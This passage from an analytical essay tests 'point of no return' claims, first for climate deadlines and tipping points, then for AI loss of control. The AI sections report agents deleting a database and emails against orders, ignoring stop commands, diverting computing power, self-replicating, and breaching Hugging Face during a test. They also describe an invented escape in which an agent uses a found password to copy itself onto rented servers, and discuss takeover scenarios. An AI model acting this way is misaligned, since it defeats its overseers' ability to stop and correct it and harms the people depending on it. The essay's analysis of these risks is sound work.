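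The announcement makes a clearly limited claim that a threshold has been passed. It would be wrong if average warming over several decades stayed below 1.5°C, although 2024 alone was already above that level. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) gives the report's title as *The Point of Return*, but UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), a page from the UN's information centre for western Europe, described the 1.5°C goal as "no longer viable" in a headline.

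| Speaker | Date | What people had to do by then | What they would otherwise lose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 1989 | 2000 | Reverse the warming, or start to stabilise it | Control of the greenhouse effect | Wrong on the stricter reading |
| Pachauri, 2007 | 2012 | Take "action" | Not stated | Uncheckable |
| IPCC, 2018 | 2030 | Cut carbon dioxide emissions about 45% from 2010 | Warming of 1.5°C with little or no overshoot | Undecided, but likely to be borne out |
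| Ocasio-Cortez, 2019 | About 2031 | "Address climate change" | The world | Undecided |
| Espinosa, 2019 | 2030 | Not stated | The chance to prevent "irreparable damage" | Uncheckable |

### Seventy-nine predictions of apocalypse

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates (61%) had passed uneventfully, according to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the predictions included no mention of uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of theirs, and other people in fewer than half. Predictions that didn't include it were easier to find online, measured by the number of web search results for each one.

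The 11 predictions made before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. If the forecasters had all been estimating the same fixed date, the later predictions should have put it closer. As a group, they were probably choosing a number of years that sounded urgent but not absurd, much as forecasters of the Soviet bomb kept saying "five years".

Nobody has a complete list of climate warnings to sample from, so the collection contains only those that two researchers found, and recent ones are easier to find. Some people appear more than once, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles, so the 48 failures are not independent. If a forecast of the end of civilization had come true, few people would be left to record it, so the failure rate was almost certain to be 100%.

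Rode and Fischbeck also counted dates for action as if they were dates for harm. In July 2009 Prince Charles said that the world had 96 months to avert "irretrievable" climate and ecosystem collapse. The 96 months ended in July 2017 with no collapse, but he had said only that collapse would be unavoidable by then, so his warning could not be checked. Rode and Fischbeck did not test ordinary climate projections, and they consider much of the underlying science solid. They advise scientists to make small, short-term predictions first, so that the public can learn how accurate their predictions are.

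### A deadline with its assumptions stated

Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, calculated a last date for action instead of announcing one. They defined the point of no return as the latest year in which people can start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a chosen target, with a chosen probability. To find it, they built a simple model that imitates the average and the spread of several dozen large climate models, and gave it emissions of the form:

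E(t) = E₀·e^(0.01t)·(1 − a)(1 − m)

Without any policy, emissions grow by 1% a year. The share of energy from sources that emit no greenhouse gases is m, and a is the share of the remaining emissions that power stations and factories capture and store. If both reach 30%, emissions are 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of what they would otherwise be. Both shares rise by a fixed number of percentage points each year from the starting year. The researchers tried later and later starting years until the chance of meeting the target fell too low.

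| Target for 2100 | Accepted risk of missing it | Yearly rise in the shares | Large-scale carbon removal later | Last year to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 33% | 2 points | No | 2035 |
| 2°C | 33% | 5 points | No | 2045 |
| 2°C | 33% | 2 points | Yes | 2042 |
| 2°C | 5% | 2 points | No | 2022 |
| 1.5°C | 33% | 2 points | No | No time left in 2018 |
| 1.5°C | 33% | 2 points | Yes | 2026 |

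The points of no return for 2°C range from 2022 to 2045, although the climate is the same in every row. The 2022 date applies if a government will accept only a 5% risk of exceeding 2°C, and the 2045 date applies if it will accept a 33% risk and can change its energy supply quickly. The climate scientist Thomas Stocker had earlier calculated a last date of 2017 for 2°C, assuming that emissions would then fall by 5% a year and ignoring uncertainty about the climate.

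Each part of the calculation can be checked, although one outcome can't refute the whole, because a target with a 67% chance of success will sometimes be missed. If emissions without new policy grow more slowly than 1% a year, or the planet warms less per tonne than the model assumes, the true date is later than 2035, and anyone can redo the calculation. The model assumes the carbon cycle responds in the same way to small and large emissions, which the researchers admit is a simplification. Very large emissions might saturate the oceans, which would make the last date earlier.

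### Putting the cause back

For a physical threshold, scientists can run a different test in a computer model. They raise the cause, such as carbon dioxide, until the system changes, then lower it to its earlier level and see whether the system recovers and how long that takes. If it never recovers at that level, it shows hysteresis, like the invented lake that stayed murky. Scientists can also leave the cause alone, disturb the system directly, and see whether it returns to its earlier state.

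A model's recovery depends only on the processes its programmers included, so if they left out a feedback that prevents recovery, the test will make the change look easier to reverse than it is. The test also can't show whether people will reduce the cause.

### Arctic summer ice

In December 2007, after a record melt, the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski said that the Arctic Ocean could lose its summer ice by 2013. He and his colleagues later extended the recent decline in ice volume in a straight line and arrived at 2016, give or take three years. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge sea ice specialist, predicted 2015 or 2016. These forecasts were wrong. Researchers conventionally call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remains. The September minimum was about 4.1 million in 2016 and about 4.2 million in 2019, the last year of Maslowski's range.

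The forecasters mistook a few years of rapid ice loss for the long-term rate. In 2025 Mark England and colleagues reported no statistically significant decline in September Arctic sea ice over the previous twenty years. They attributed this largely to natural variation temporarily offsetting warming, and expected the decline to resume.

Wadhams and others also feared that losing ice would cause further loss. Ice reflects sunlight and dark water absorbs it, so an ice-free summer would warm the ocean and make it harder for ice to form again. Steffen Tietsche and colleagues tested this in *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice* (2011). In a climate model simulation of the twenty-first century, they removed all the Arctic sea ice at the start of summer and let the model continue. The ocean absorbed extra heat but, without ice to insulate it, lost that heat to the air in autumn and winter,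 and much of the heat then escaped to space. The ice typically returned within two years.

The ice returned to the amount that matched the simulated climate of that year, not to the 1980 amount. The experiment therefore shows that one ice-free summer would not by itself keep the Arctic ice-free, but it does not show that the ice would come back while the planet kept warming. Kyle Armour and colleagues (2011) tested this more fully by raising carbon dioxide in another model until the sea ice disappeared even in winter, then lowering it again. The ice came back along nearly the same path. In these models, summer ice depends on temperature and has no point of no return of its own.

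### West Antarctica

On 12 May 2014 the glaciologist Eric Rignot announced at a NASA press conference that glaciers flowing into the Amundsen Sea in West Antarctica "have passed the point of no return". His team had used satellite radar to track the glaciers' grounding lines, the places where ice resting on the sea bed begins to float. The lines had retreated by tens of kilometres in places since 1992, and the team found no hill or ridge further inland that would stop the retreat. The glaciers hold enough ice to raise sea level by about 1.2 metres.

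The argument depends on the shape of the sea bed, which slopes downwards inland, so a retreating grounding line moves into deeper water, where the ice is thicker. In a standard simplified theory, the flow of ice across the line, q, depends on the thickness there, h:

q ∝ h^4.75

If the ice at the line is 10% thicker, about 57% more flows out. The line then retreats further, and the process can continue without any more warming. The formula leaves out the floating ice shelves in front of the glaciers, which slow the flow by pressing against islands and the sides of bays.

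Also in May 2014, Ian Joughin and colleagues published simulations of Thwaites, one of the largest of these glaciers. They concluded that the early stage of collapse had probably begun, but that the rapid stage would not start for another 200 to 900 years. Most people who heard "unstoppable" on the news would not have guessed that the timescale was so long.

In 2023 Emily Hill and colleagues tested whether the retreat already sustains itself. In three ice-sheet models, they briefly increased the melting beneath the floating ice, then returned it to its earlier rate. The grounding lines retreated slightly, then moved back towards their starting positions. This counts against the claim that the glaciers had already passed a point beyond which they would keep retreating even if the water cooled. However, two of the models started from an ice sheet they had adjusted to be in balance, whereas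 the real glaciers are losing ice.

In a companion study, Ronja Reese and colleagues examined what would happen if the ocean stayed as warm as it is now, and could not rule out that the glaciers would begin an irreversible retreat over the following centuries. In 2025 Tim van den Akker and colleagues started their simulations from the actual rates of ice thinning and found that present ocean temperatures were enough to make Thwaites and its neighbour Pine Island collapse, though again over centuries or longer.

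Rignot's claim therefore seems plausible if it means that the glaciers will collapse unless the ocean cools, but the 2023 test counts against it if it means that cooling could no longer save them. Nobody has a way to cool the ocean there soon, and Kaitlin Naughten and colleagues (2023) found that it warms by similar amounts this century under most emissions scenarios. The claim is undecided, and direct observation may not settle it for several hundred years.

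If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapses, it will be far harder to restore than summer sea ice. In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2020), Julius Garbe and colleagues simulated warming and then cooling the whole of Antarctica. In their model, West Antarctica did not regain its present size until temperatures had fallen to at least 1°C below pre-industrial levels.

### Warm-water corals

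In October 2025 about 160 scientists, led from the University of Exeter, published the *Global Tipping Points Report*, which announced that warm-water coral reefs were crossing their threshold. Their central estimate was 1.2°C of global warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C, and the planet had already warmed by about 1.4°C. The claim that corals have passed the threshold therefore relies on the central estimate, since 1.4°C is below the top of the range.

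When water stays too warm, corals expel the algae that feed them and turn white, and many then starve. Terry Hughes and colleagues found in 2018 that the typical gap between severe bleachings of the same reef had shrunk to about six years, down from 25–30 years in the early 1980s. Even the fastest-growing corals need ten years or more to recover fully.

Suppose, with invented figures, that coral cover doubles every ten years and that each heatwave kills half of it. With a heatwave every ten years, the reef holds steady. With one every five years, cover falls by about 29% between heatwaves, and after thirty years only an eighth remains. Even then, the reef would not have crossed the kind of threshold an ice sheet has, because the corals would grow back if heatwaves became less frequent and enough healthy coral survived to reseed it.

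Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs are declining but disputed the report's conclusion. He pointed to evidence that corals can adapt and argued that some reefs could remain viable even at 2°C. He also feared that people would give up on reefs they believed were lost. According to the report, some reefs would survive, but only in scattered refuges unless temperatures fall back to 1.2°C and eventually to 1°C.

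Some reefs do seem to get stuck in a degraded state. Mumby's own 2007 model of Caribbean reefs had two stable states, one dominated by coral and one by seaweed. Disease had killed most of the sea urchins that grazed the seaweed, and without them the coral could not easily return. Since recovery depends on local grazing as well as temperature, a single global threshold may fit the average reef reasonably well but be badly wrong for many individual reefs. Researchers can't cool the tropical oceans to test whether reefs recover, and their models differ on how fast corals adapt, so the claim that reefs have passed the point of no return is undecided.

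### A repair that takes eighty years

People have reversed the cause of the damage in one real case, the loss of ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later tightened the limits until production almost stopped.

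Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer recovers as the chlorine declines. Recovery is slow because the gases that release the chlorine take a long time to break down. If a gas has an average lifetime of τ years, the fraction left t years after emissions stop is e^(−t/τ). CFC-12 has a lifetime of about 100 years, so 61% remains after 50 years. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

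The Antarctic ozone loss was thus irreversible within the lifetimes of most of the diplomats of 1987, but not within their grandchildren's. The outcome described in the warning was averted. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, a world without CFC regulation lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065. In 2025 Peidong Wang and colleagues found that the pattern of recovery over Antarctica matched the effect of declining chlorine, with 95% confidence that natural variation did not explain it.

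### When emissions stop

If people stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air, warming would roughly stop too, but the planet would not cool. The oceans would still be catching up with the heat already trapped, which pushes temperatures up, while the oceans and plants would go on absorbing carbon dioxide, which pushes temperatures down. These two effects nearly cancel. Andrew MacDougall and colleagues (2020) compared 18 models in which people emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and then stopped. Fifty years after emissions stopped, the temperature had changed by between −0.36 and +0.29°C, with an average of −0.07°C.

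Many earlier warnings made future warming sound more settled than it was by confusing an end to emissions with a constant concentration of greenhouse gases. Salon wrote in 2007 that another 0.6°C was probably unavoidable "even if we stop emitting tomorrow". The IPCC's figure of 0.6°C applied to a constant concentration, which people would have to keep emitting to maintain.

Yet stopping warming does not reverse it. The IPCC wrote in 2018 that the warming people have already caused will persist for centuries to millennia. To reverse it sooner, they would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted adds about 0.45°C. If removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warms it, bringing the temperature down from UNEP's new peak of about 1.75°C to 1.5°C would require removing about 550 billion tonnes,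 or fourteen years of emissions at the rate Allen used. At his £200 a tonne, that would cost about £110 trillion. Cutting methane, which breaks down in about a decade, could provide some of the cooling for less money.

Warming above 1.5°C can therefore be reversed by 2100 if someone can remove carbon on that scale, though the IPCC questions how feasible and sustainable such removal would be. Even if the removal succeeds, sea levels will keep rising, because the deep ocean warms slowly and ice sheets take centuries to respond.

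### The argument over the phrase

In the December 2024 paper *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Robert Kopp, a sea-level scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues criticized the term "tipping points". They argued that it covers processes with little in common, and that thresholds nobody can locate are a poor basis for policy. They also complained that it leads people to mistake 1.5°C, a limit governments negotiated, for a physical threshold. The history of the twelve-year slogan supports that last complaint.

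Tim Lenton, who led the *Global Tipping Points Report*, and other researchers who use the phrase "tipping point" defend it as the name of a specific kind of change, one that keeps itself going once it passes a threshold. They say governments should plan for such changes even when they are unlikely, just as a household insures against fire. They also apply the idea to helpful changes, such as solar power becoming so cheap that its growth makes it cheaper still.

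Arctic summer ice gives both sides some support. In 2008, Lenton and colleagues put it on an influential list of possible tipping elements, although nobody had shown that it had a threshold. Kopp and colleagues can cite this as an example of how loosely people use the phrase. But David Armstrong McKay, Lenton and others removed summer ice when they revised the list in 2022, because of the kind of evidence that Tietsche and Armour had produced. The category was therefore definite enough for evidence to rule out a member.

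An engineer planning a sea wall in the Maldives needs to know more than whether a glacier has tipped, because the wall's height depends on how fast the water will rise over the next fifty years. In Joughin's simulations, Thwaites Glacier has begun to collapse but adds less than a quarter of a millimetre a year to sea level for the rest of this century.

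## How has loss of control of AI been defined, and can the definitions be tested?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition of "loss of control" that would suit AI. They found that writers on AI apply the phrase to events as severe as human extinction, and disagree about whether control must be gone for good. They also found that American road-safety officials use it for a car that turns away from the driver's intended path, and aviation authorities for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path. In both cases, the driver or pilot can regain control after a few seconds.

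### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly"

The International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, changed its definition of loss of control between editions. The 2025 edition required AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) required that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Six months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still used the older wording.

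"No clear path" describes what people know. An outsider could check it by asking the engineers in charge for a plan they expect to work. If they have none, the definition applies, but it could stop applying as soon as someone thinks of one. The newer wording describes how hard it is to regain control, whether or not anyone knows how to do it. That is more stable but harder to observe, because nobody knows the cost of regaining control until someone has paid it. The report also gives no figure for "extremely". Regaining control cheaply would disprove a claim that control had been lost in this sense. Spending 50 billion dollars and failing would show that the task was extremely costly, but not that it was impossible, since another method might still work.

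*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its advice to emergency planners on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It notes that an "impossible" case need not end in extinction, because people might survive indefinitely in a marginal position. The distinction matters because an "extremely costly" case is still worth fighting, but responders may be unable to tell during an incident which kind they face.

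The 2026 edition covers only active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people overseeing it. It leaves out passive loss, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them. It also separates loss of control from the ordinary misbehaviour of present systems. Because the definition requires the system to be outside "anyone's" control, a model that criminals steal and successfully direct would not count.

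### Losing the ability to shut a model down

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's definition of loss of control covers any risk that arises when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Losing any one of these three abilities would be enough, even temporarily.

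Engineers could test for this by repeatedly ordering a model to stop and counting the failures. If "reliably" means at least 999 times in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 successful stops in a row to be 95% confident that the model met that standard, while a handful of failures in the first hundred would show that it did not. But the Code doesn't specify a rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, so success in tests may also be poor evidence about real use.

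Read literally, the Code's definition covers things that have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, which wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. Another agent, OpenAI's Operator, bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", one that could significantly affect the European market and spread widely. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* supports this narrower reading, since it tells companies to settle doubts about the Code's list of risks by considering the probability and severity of the harm. The narrower reading is more sensible but harder to test, because it is easier to count failed shutdowns than to agree on which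 ones were significant.

The number of cases so far also depends on which reading is used. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The paper also cites a monitoring project that has documented hundreds of incidents of deceptive or otherwise worrying behaviour, yet it reports that nobody had confirmed a real case of loss of control by June 2026. That is consistent if loss of control has to be severe or lasting, but under the literal reading of the Code the outage could already count.

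### Deviation, bounded and strict

Stix and colleagues tried to work out what writers on AI mean by the phrase from the disasters they describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then divided events into three levels:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great harm and is difficult but possible to contain.
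- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about 1.4 billion dollars. This is the 1 billion dollar threshold that American officials used in 2011 to decide whether a cyberattack on data was a national event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the twelve scenarios were bounded loss of control and four were strict. Since none fell below the line, Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control.

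They plotted the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both scores came from the same formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The threshold of $1.4 billion scores 62. A dollar threshold is easier to check than "extremely costly" or "reliably", because accountants can estimate the damage, and most incidents will be far enough from the line that small errors don't matter. But the scenarios said little about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both scores, and the second score adds no information. As a result, a failure that did $2 billion of damage in an hour and then ended would be bounded loss of control, while an agent that nobody could ever remove from the internet would be a deviation if it did only $5 million of damage.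 Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money is an imperfect measure and their boundaries are inexact.

The line between bounded and strict loss of control is harder to observe. Nobody would be left to confirm an extinction. If people survived under AI systems they could not remove, they could not tell a permanent loss from a long bounded one unless it ended. Stix and colleagues also call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because it may be difficult to say when it happened. This is one reason to watch for early signs, as *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes.

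### An agent that gets out for two days

An invented incident shows how the definitions differ more clearly than the real incidents of 2026 do, because all its facts are known. A company is testing a coding agent in a sealed-off part of its network. At 9 a.m. on Friday, the agent finds a password left in a file, uses it to rent servers from a cloud company and starts a copy of itself on them. The engineers switch off the original but cannot find the copy. At 9 a.m. on Sunday, the cloud company traces the copy and disconnects it. A search finds no other copies, and the investigation and repairs cost $3 million.

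On a literal reading of the EU Code, the company lost control for two days, because it could not shut the copy down. If the Code covers only systemic risks, the company probably did not lose control, though the escape should make it reconsider how likely a worse one is. Stix and colleagues would class the incident as a deviation, because the damage was less than a four-hundredth of their threshold. The incident does not meet the International AI Safety Report's 2026 definition either, because regaining control took little time or money. Under the report's 2025 wording, the company had lost control on Saturday, when there was no clear path to regaining it, but not by Sunday morning, when there was one.

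Someone who announced on Saturday that control was lost in the 2026 sense would have been predicting that regaining it would be extremely costly, and that prediction would have been wrong by Sunday. It is also debatable whether the copy was ever outside "anyone's" control, since the cloud company could have disconnected it at any time but did not know it needed to.

Changing one detail at a time changes the verdicts:

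| What happens | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code, read literally | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy runs for two days and costs 3 million dollars | Not lost | Lost for two days | Deviation, so not lost |
| The copy also corrupts payment records, doing 2 billion dollars of damage | Not lost, if stopping it was still cheap | Lost for two days | Bounded loss of control |
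| The copy does almost no damage, but nobody ever finds it | Lost, if finding it is extremely costly or impossible | Lost | Deviation, so not lost |

The International AI Safety Report's definition depends on how hard it is to regain control, while Stix and colleagues' threshold depends on the damage. A brief but ruinous escape would therefore meet only Stix and colleagues' threshold, and a permanent but harmless one would meet only the report's definition. The report was describing particularly severe scenarios, so its definition may not be meant to cover the harmless case, but it does not exclude it. Stix and colleagues' threshold would miss the permanent escape, which is the only one of the two that involves a point of no return.

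### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because the sun would rise without any help.

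They illustrate the idea with an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C. That person has to be able to choose the temperature and change it later. The heating also needs a feedback loop: it senses the temperature, decides whether to act, acts, and senses again. A heating system with a broken temperature sensor has no such loop, even if its boiler is powerful.

The system must also have enough different responses, and enough strength, to deal with whatever disturbs it. The cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in 1956. If 100 kinds of fault can occur, each needing its own repair, and the staff know only 60 repairs, 40 kinds will go uncorrected. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit together, so that one department does not turn off the heating to save fuel after another has turned it on.

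On this account, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence people have made with AI. The courts' goals are unchanged and no AI system has escaped, but the staff cannot check everything that arrives. In the two-day escape, the engineers knew they had to stop the copy but could not find it, while the cloud company could shut it down but had no reason to. The feedback loop between the two companies was broken until Sunday, when it started working again.

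Control is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on who should have it and over what. When Air Canada's chatbot offered a discount against company policy, the airline lost some control over its prices but not over its aircraft. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose some control to AI far weaker than a superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. If they are right, the claim "we have lost control" can be true without being alarming, and a partial loss is not evidence that people have passed a point of no return.

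A claim of this kind can be tested once it specifies the people, their goal and how reliably they must achieve it. Suppose a court aims to check 95% of digital evidence within 30 days. If AI fakes cut the share to 60%, the court has lost some control, and if new staff bring it back to 95%, the court has regained it. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the people who set the goal, so the court could decide that 95% is no longer attainable, adopt a target of 60% and declare itself back in control. To prevent this, somebody has to record the goal in advance, just as a warning has to be judged by its original wording.

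### The day it becomes too late to help

In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) defines the "point of no return" as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day could come while AI systems still appear to be under control, years before they visibly run anything.

In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still locked in a laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals will soon build and release their own. In another, weaker systems have become so profitable that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development. In a third, AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that governments will not take the danger seriously.

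The difference between the date of an AI takeover and the last date for preventing it matters to anyone making plans. If AI systems were going to take over in 2042 but nobody could prevent it after 2035, a researcher whose work would be ready in 2037 might think it was five years early when it was actually two years late. Aengenheyster and colleagues could calculate a last date for climate action because they had equations linking emissions to temperature, but nobody has equations linking a researcher's efforts to what AI companies and governments will do.

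Kokotajlo's point of no return is hard to observe because nothing visible has to happen when people reach it. To know that it has passed, someone would have to know that nothing people could still try would make much difference. A later success would show that the point had not passed, but a failure would prove little, since the attempt may have been a poor one. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun.

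A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return depends on the means available. Whether someone can still catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that his definition refers to a particular "we". But that group is small. If safety researchers lose their influence while a government can still shut down the data centres, only the researchers have passed the point of no return.

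In two of Kokotajlo's three examples, the main obstacle is other people's unwillingness to act, which may not last. At a "soft" point of no return, people could still turn AI systems off, but governments no longer have the will to do it. A commenter on *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* objects that political will can come back, and Condoleezza Rice made a similar point about countries seeking nuclear weapons. A claim of this kind is easier to check if it includes how long the unwillingness will last, for example that no government will order a shutdown before 2035.

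### Permanence and arbitrary dates

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people's failure to regain control by some date does not show that they never will. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilization that nobody can repair, and a lasting loss of people's influence over their future. They say a study that measures whether people had recovered by a certain date should report exactly that. To claim permanence, it must also explain why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable.

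Lake Veluwe was still murky in 1985 but clear in 1996, so it would have been a mistake to conclude in 1985 that the damage was permanent. A more limited claim, such as that a named agency cannot clear the lake within six years, avoids this mistake because it doesn't cover later years. Even a limited claim needs evidence that somebody seriously tried. If an escaped AI agent is still running after a year because nobody has looked for it, that is not evidence that nobody could have stopped it.

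Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating a probability of permanent loss as if it measured how irreversible something is. They divide the total probability of a permanent outcome in two:

P(permanent outcome) = p(1 − Q) + g

Here p is the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if a catastrophe happens. The last term, g, is the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without any catastrophe, for example because people gradually hand over their decisions and cannot take them back.

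Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and that 20 of those 100 end in permanent loss. Then 1 − Q, the share of catastrophes that end in permanent loss, is 20%. New safeguards prevent 70 of the 80 recoverable catastrophes and 10 of the 20 permanent ones. Of the 20 catastrophes that remain, 10 are permanent, so 1 − Q rises to 50%. Someone looking only at that figure would think the danger had become more irreversible, even though the number of futures that end in permanent loss has halved.

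Their demand for an explanation is reasonable, but "realistic" also needs a definition, since a way back may be realistic for a government but not for a company. Suppose an escaped agent copies itself across the internet. Each week engineers delete 90% of the copies, and each surviving copy turns into twelve by the following week. The number of copies then grows by 20% a week, for the same reason that bentgrass spreads faster than crews can kill it. Those figures would explain why the engineers are failing, which is better evidence of lost control than a missed deadline. But if another team could delete 95% of the copies each week, the number would fall by 40% a week.

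## What claims that AI is past control have been made, and which can be checked?

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), warned in *Science* about machines that act too quickly for people to interrupt. He compared them to a car that hits a wall before the driver can brake. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine should be sure its purpose is the one they really want, because its action may be "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene".

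Wiener's warning is conditional, and a stock market accident has since met the condition. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at the American trading firm Knight Capital caused its software to make unwanted trades. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. The exchanges let most of the trades stand, and within a year Knight had merged with a competitor. The warning proved right for that firm, although the software was far simpler than modern AI.

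Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program was one of Wiener's examples, replied in *Science* that a machine "does not possess a will". But Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having a will. Knight's software, for example, ruined the firm without one, by following its code.

The best-known warning of the chatbot era was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", though people often quote this as a prediction. It also asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Because this request specified who should act, above what threshold and for how long, anyone could see by that autumn that the leading companies had ignored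 it. The warning about losing control cannot be checked, because the letter did not say what would show that this had happened, or by when.

### Past the event horizon

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves in a laboratory test. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in April 2025 that leading models could do many of the separate steps needed to replicate but did not yet pose a credible threat of doing so on their own. Other researchers could test whether AI systems had crossed the Fudan threshold. Crossing it was not a point of no return, since the Fudan team could delete the copies.

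Six months later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post called *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can come back, so Altman was claiming that AI had passed the point of no return, though he considered this good news. Nobody can check the claim, because he did not say what people could no longer undo. He also predicted in the post that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". That prediction came true in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

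Rolling Stone India's *2025 Was the Year AI Crossed the Point of No Return* made a claim about culture and the economy. It described AI-made images flooding the internet, chatbot users falling into delusions, and an American economy that depended on spending on data centres. It concluded that AI was "no longer possible to ignore or slow down" because the major companies had "sunk too many resources" into it. This is Collingridge's argument about entrenchment, and it may well be right that the cost of slowing AI down is rising.

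But the article gave no measure of how entrenched AI had become, so its general claim can't be checked. Some of its own examples were reversals. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Character.ai, a company that lets people talk to invented characters, banned minors from open-ended chats. The narrower claim that nobody could slow AI down was wrong, at least for one company over a few weeks, because OpenAI slowed its own work the following August.

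*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, March 2026) based a similar claim on three incidents in three weeks. A coding agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its work. Another agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk and ignored her repeated orders to stop. In China, an agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a group campaigning against the development of superintelligence, wrote that three such incidents in three weeks are a pattern, though one alone would be a curiosity.

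Three incidents are weak evidence of a pattern unless one knows how many agents were running. Suppose people start a million agent tasks a day and one in 10 million goes badly wrong. In three weeks, 21 million tasks would produce about two incidents, even though agents almost always behaved. A low failure rate is also little comfort, because a hundred times as many tasks would produce ten incidents a day.

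If "rogue" means disobeying a direct instruction, the deleted emails are enough to show that Krueger was right. He did not claim that the situation was irreversible, though a reader who saw only his headline could easily have thought he did. The Meta director stopped her agent by what Krueger calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug, and he believes governments could still shut down advanced AI development everywhere by controlling or eliminating the specialised chips it needs.

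### The agents that left their tests

Four months later the incidents became more serious. In the week of 13 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI said the attack came from its own unreleased models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

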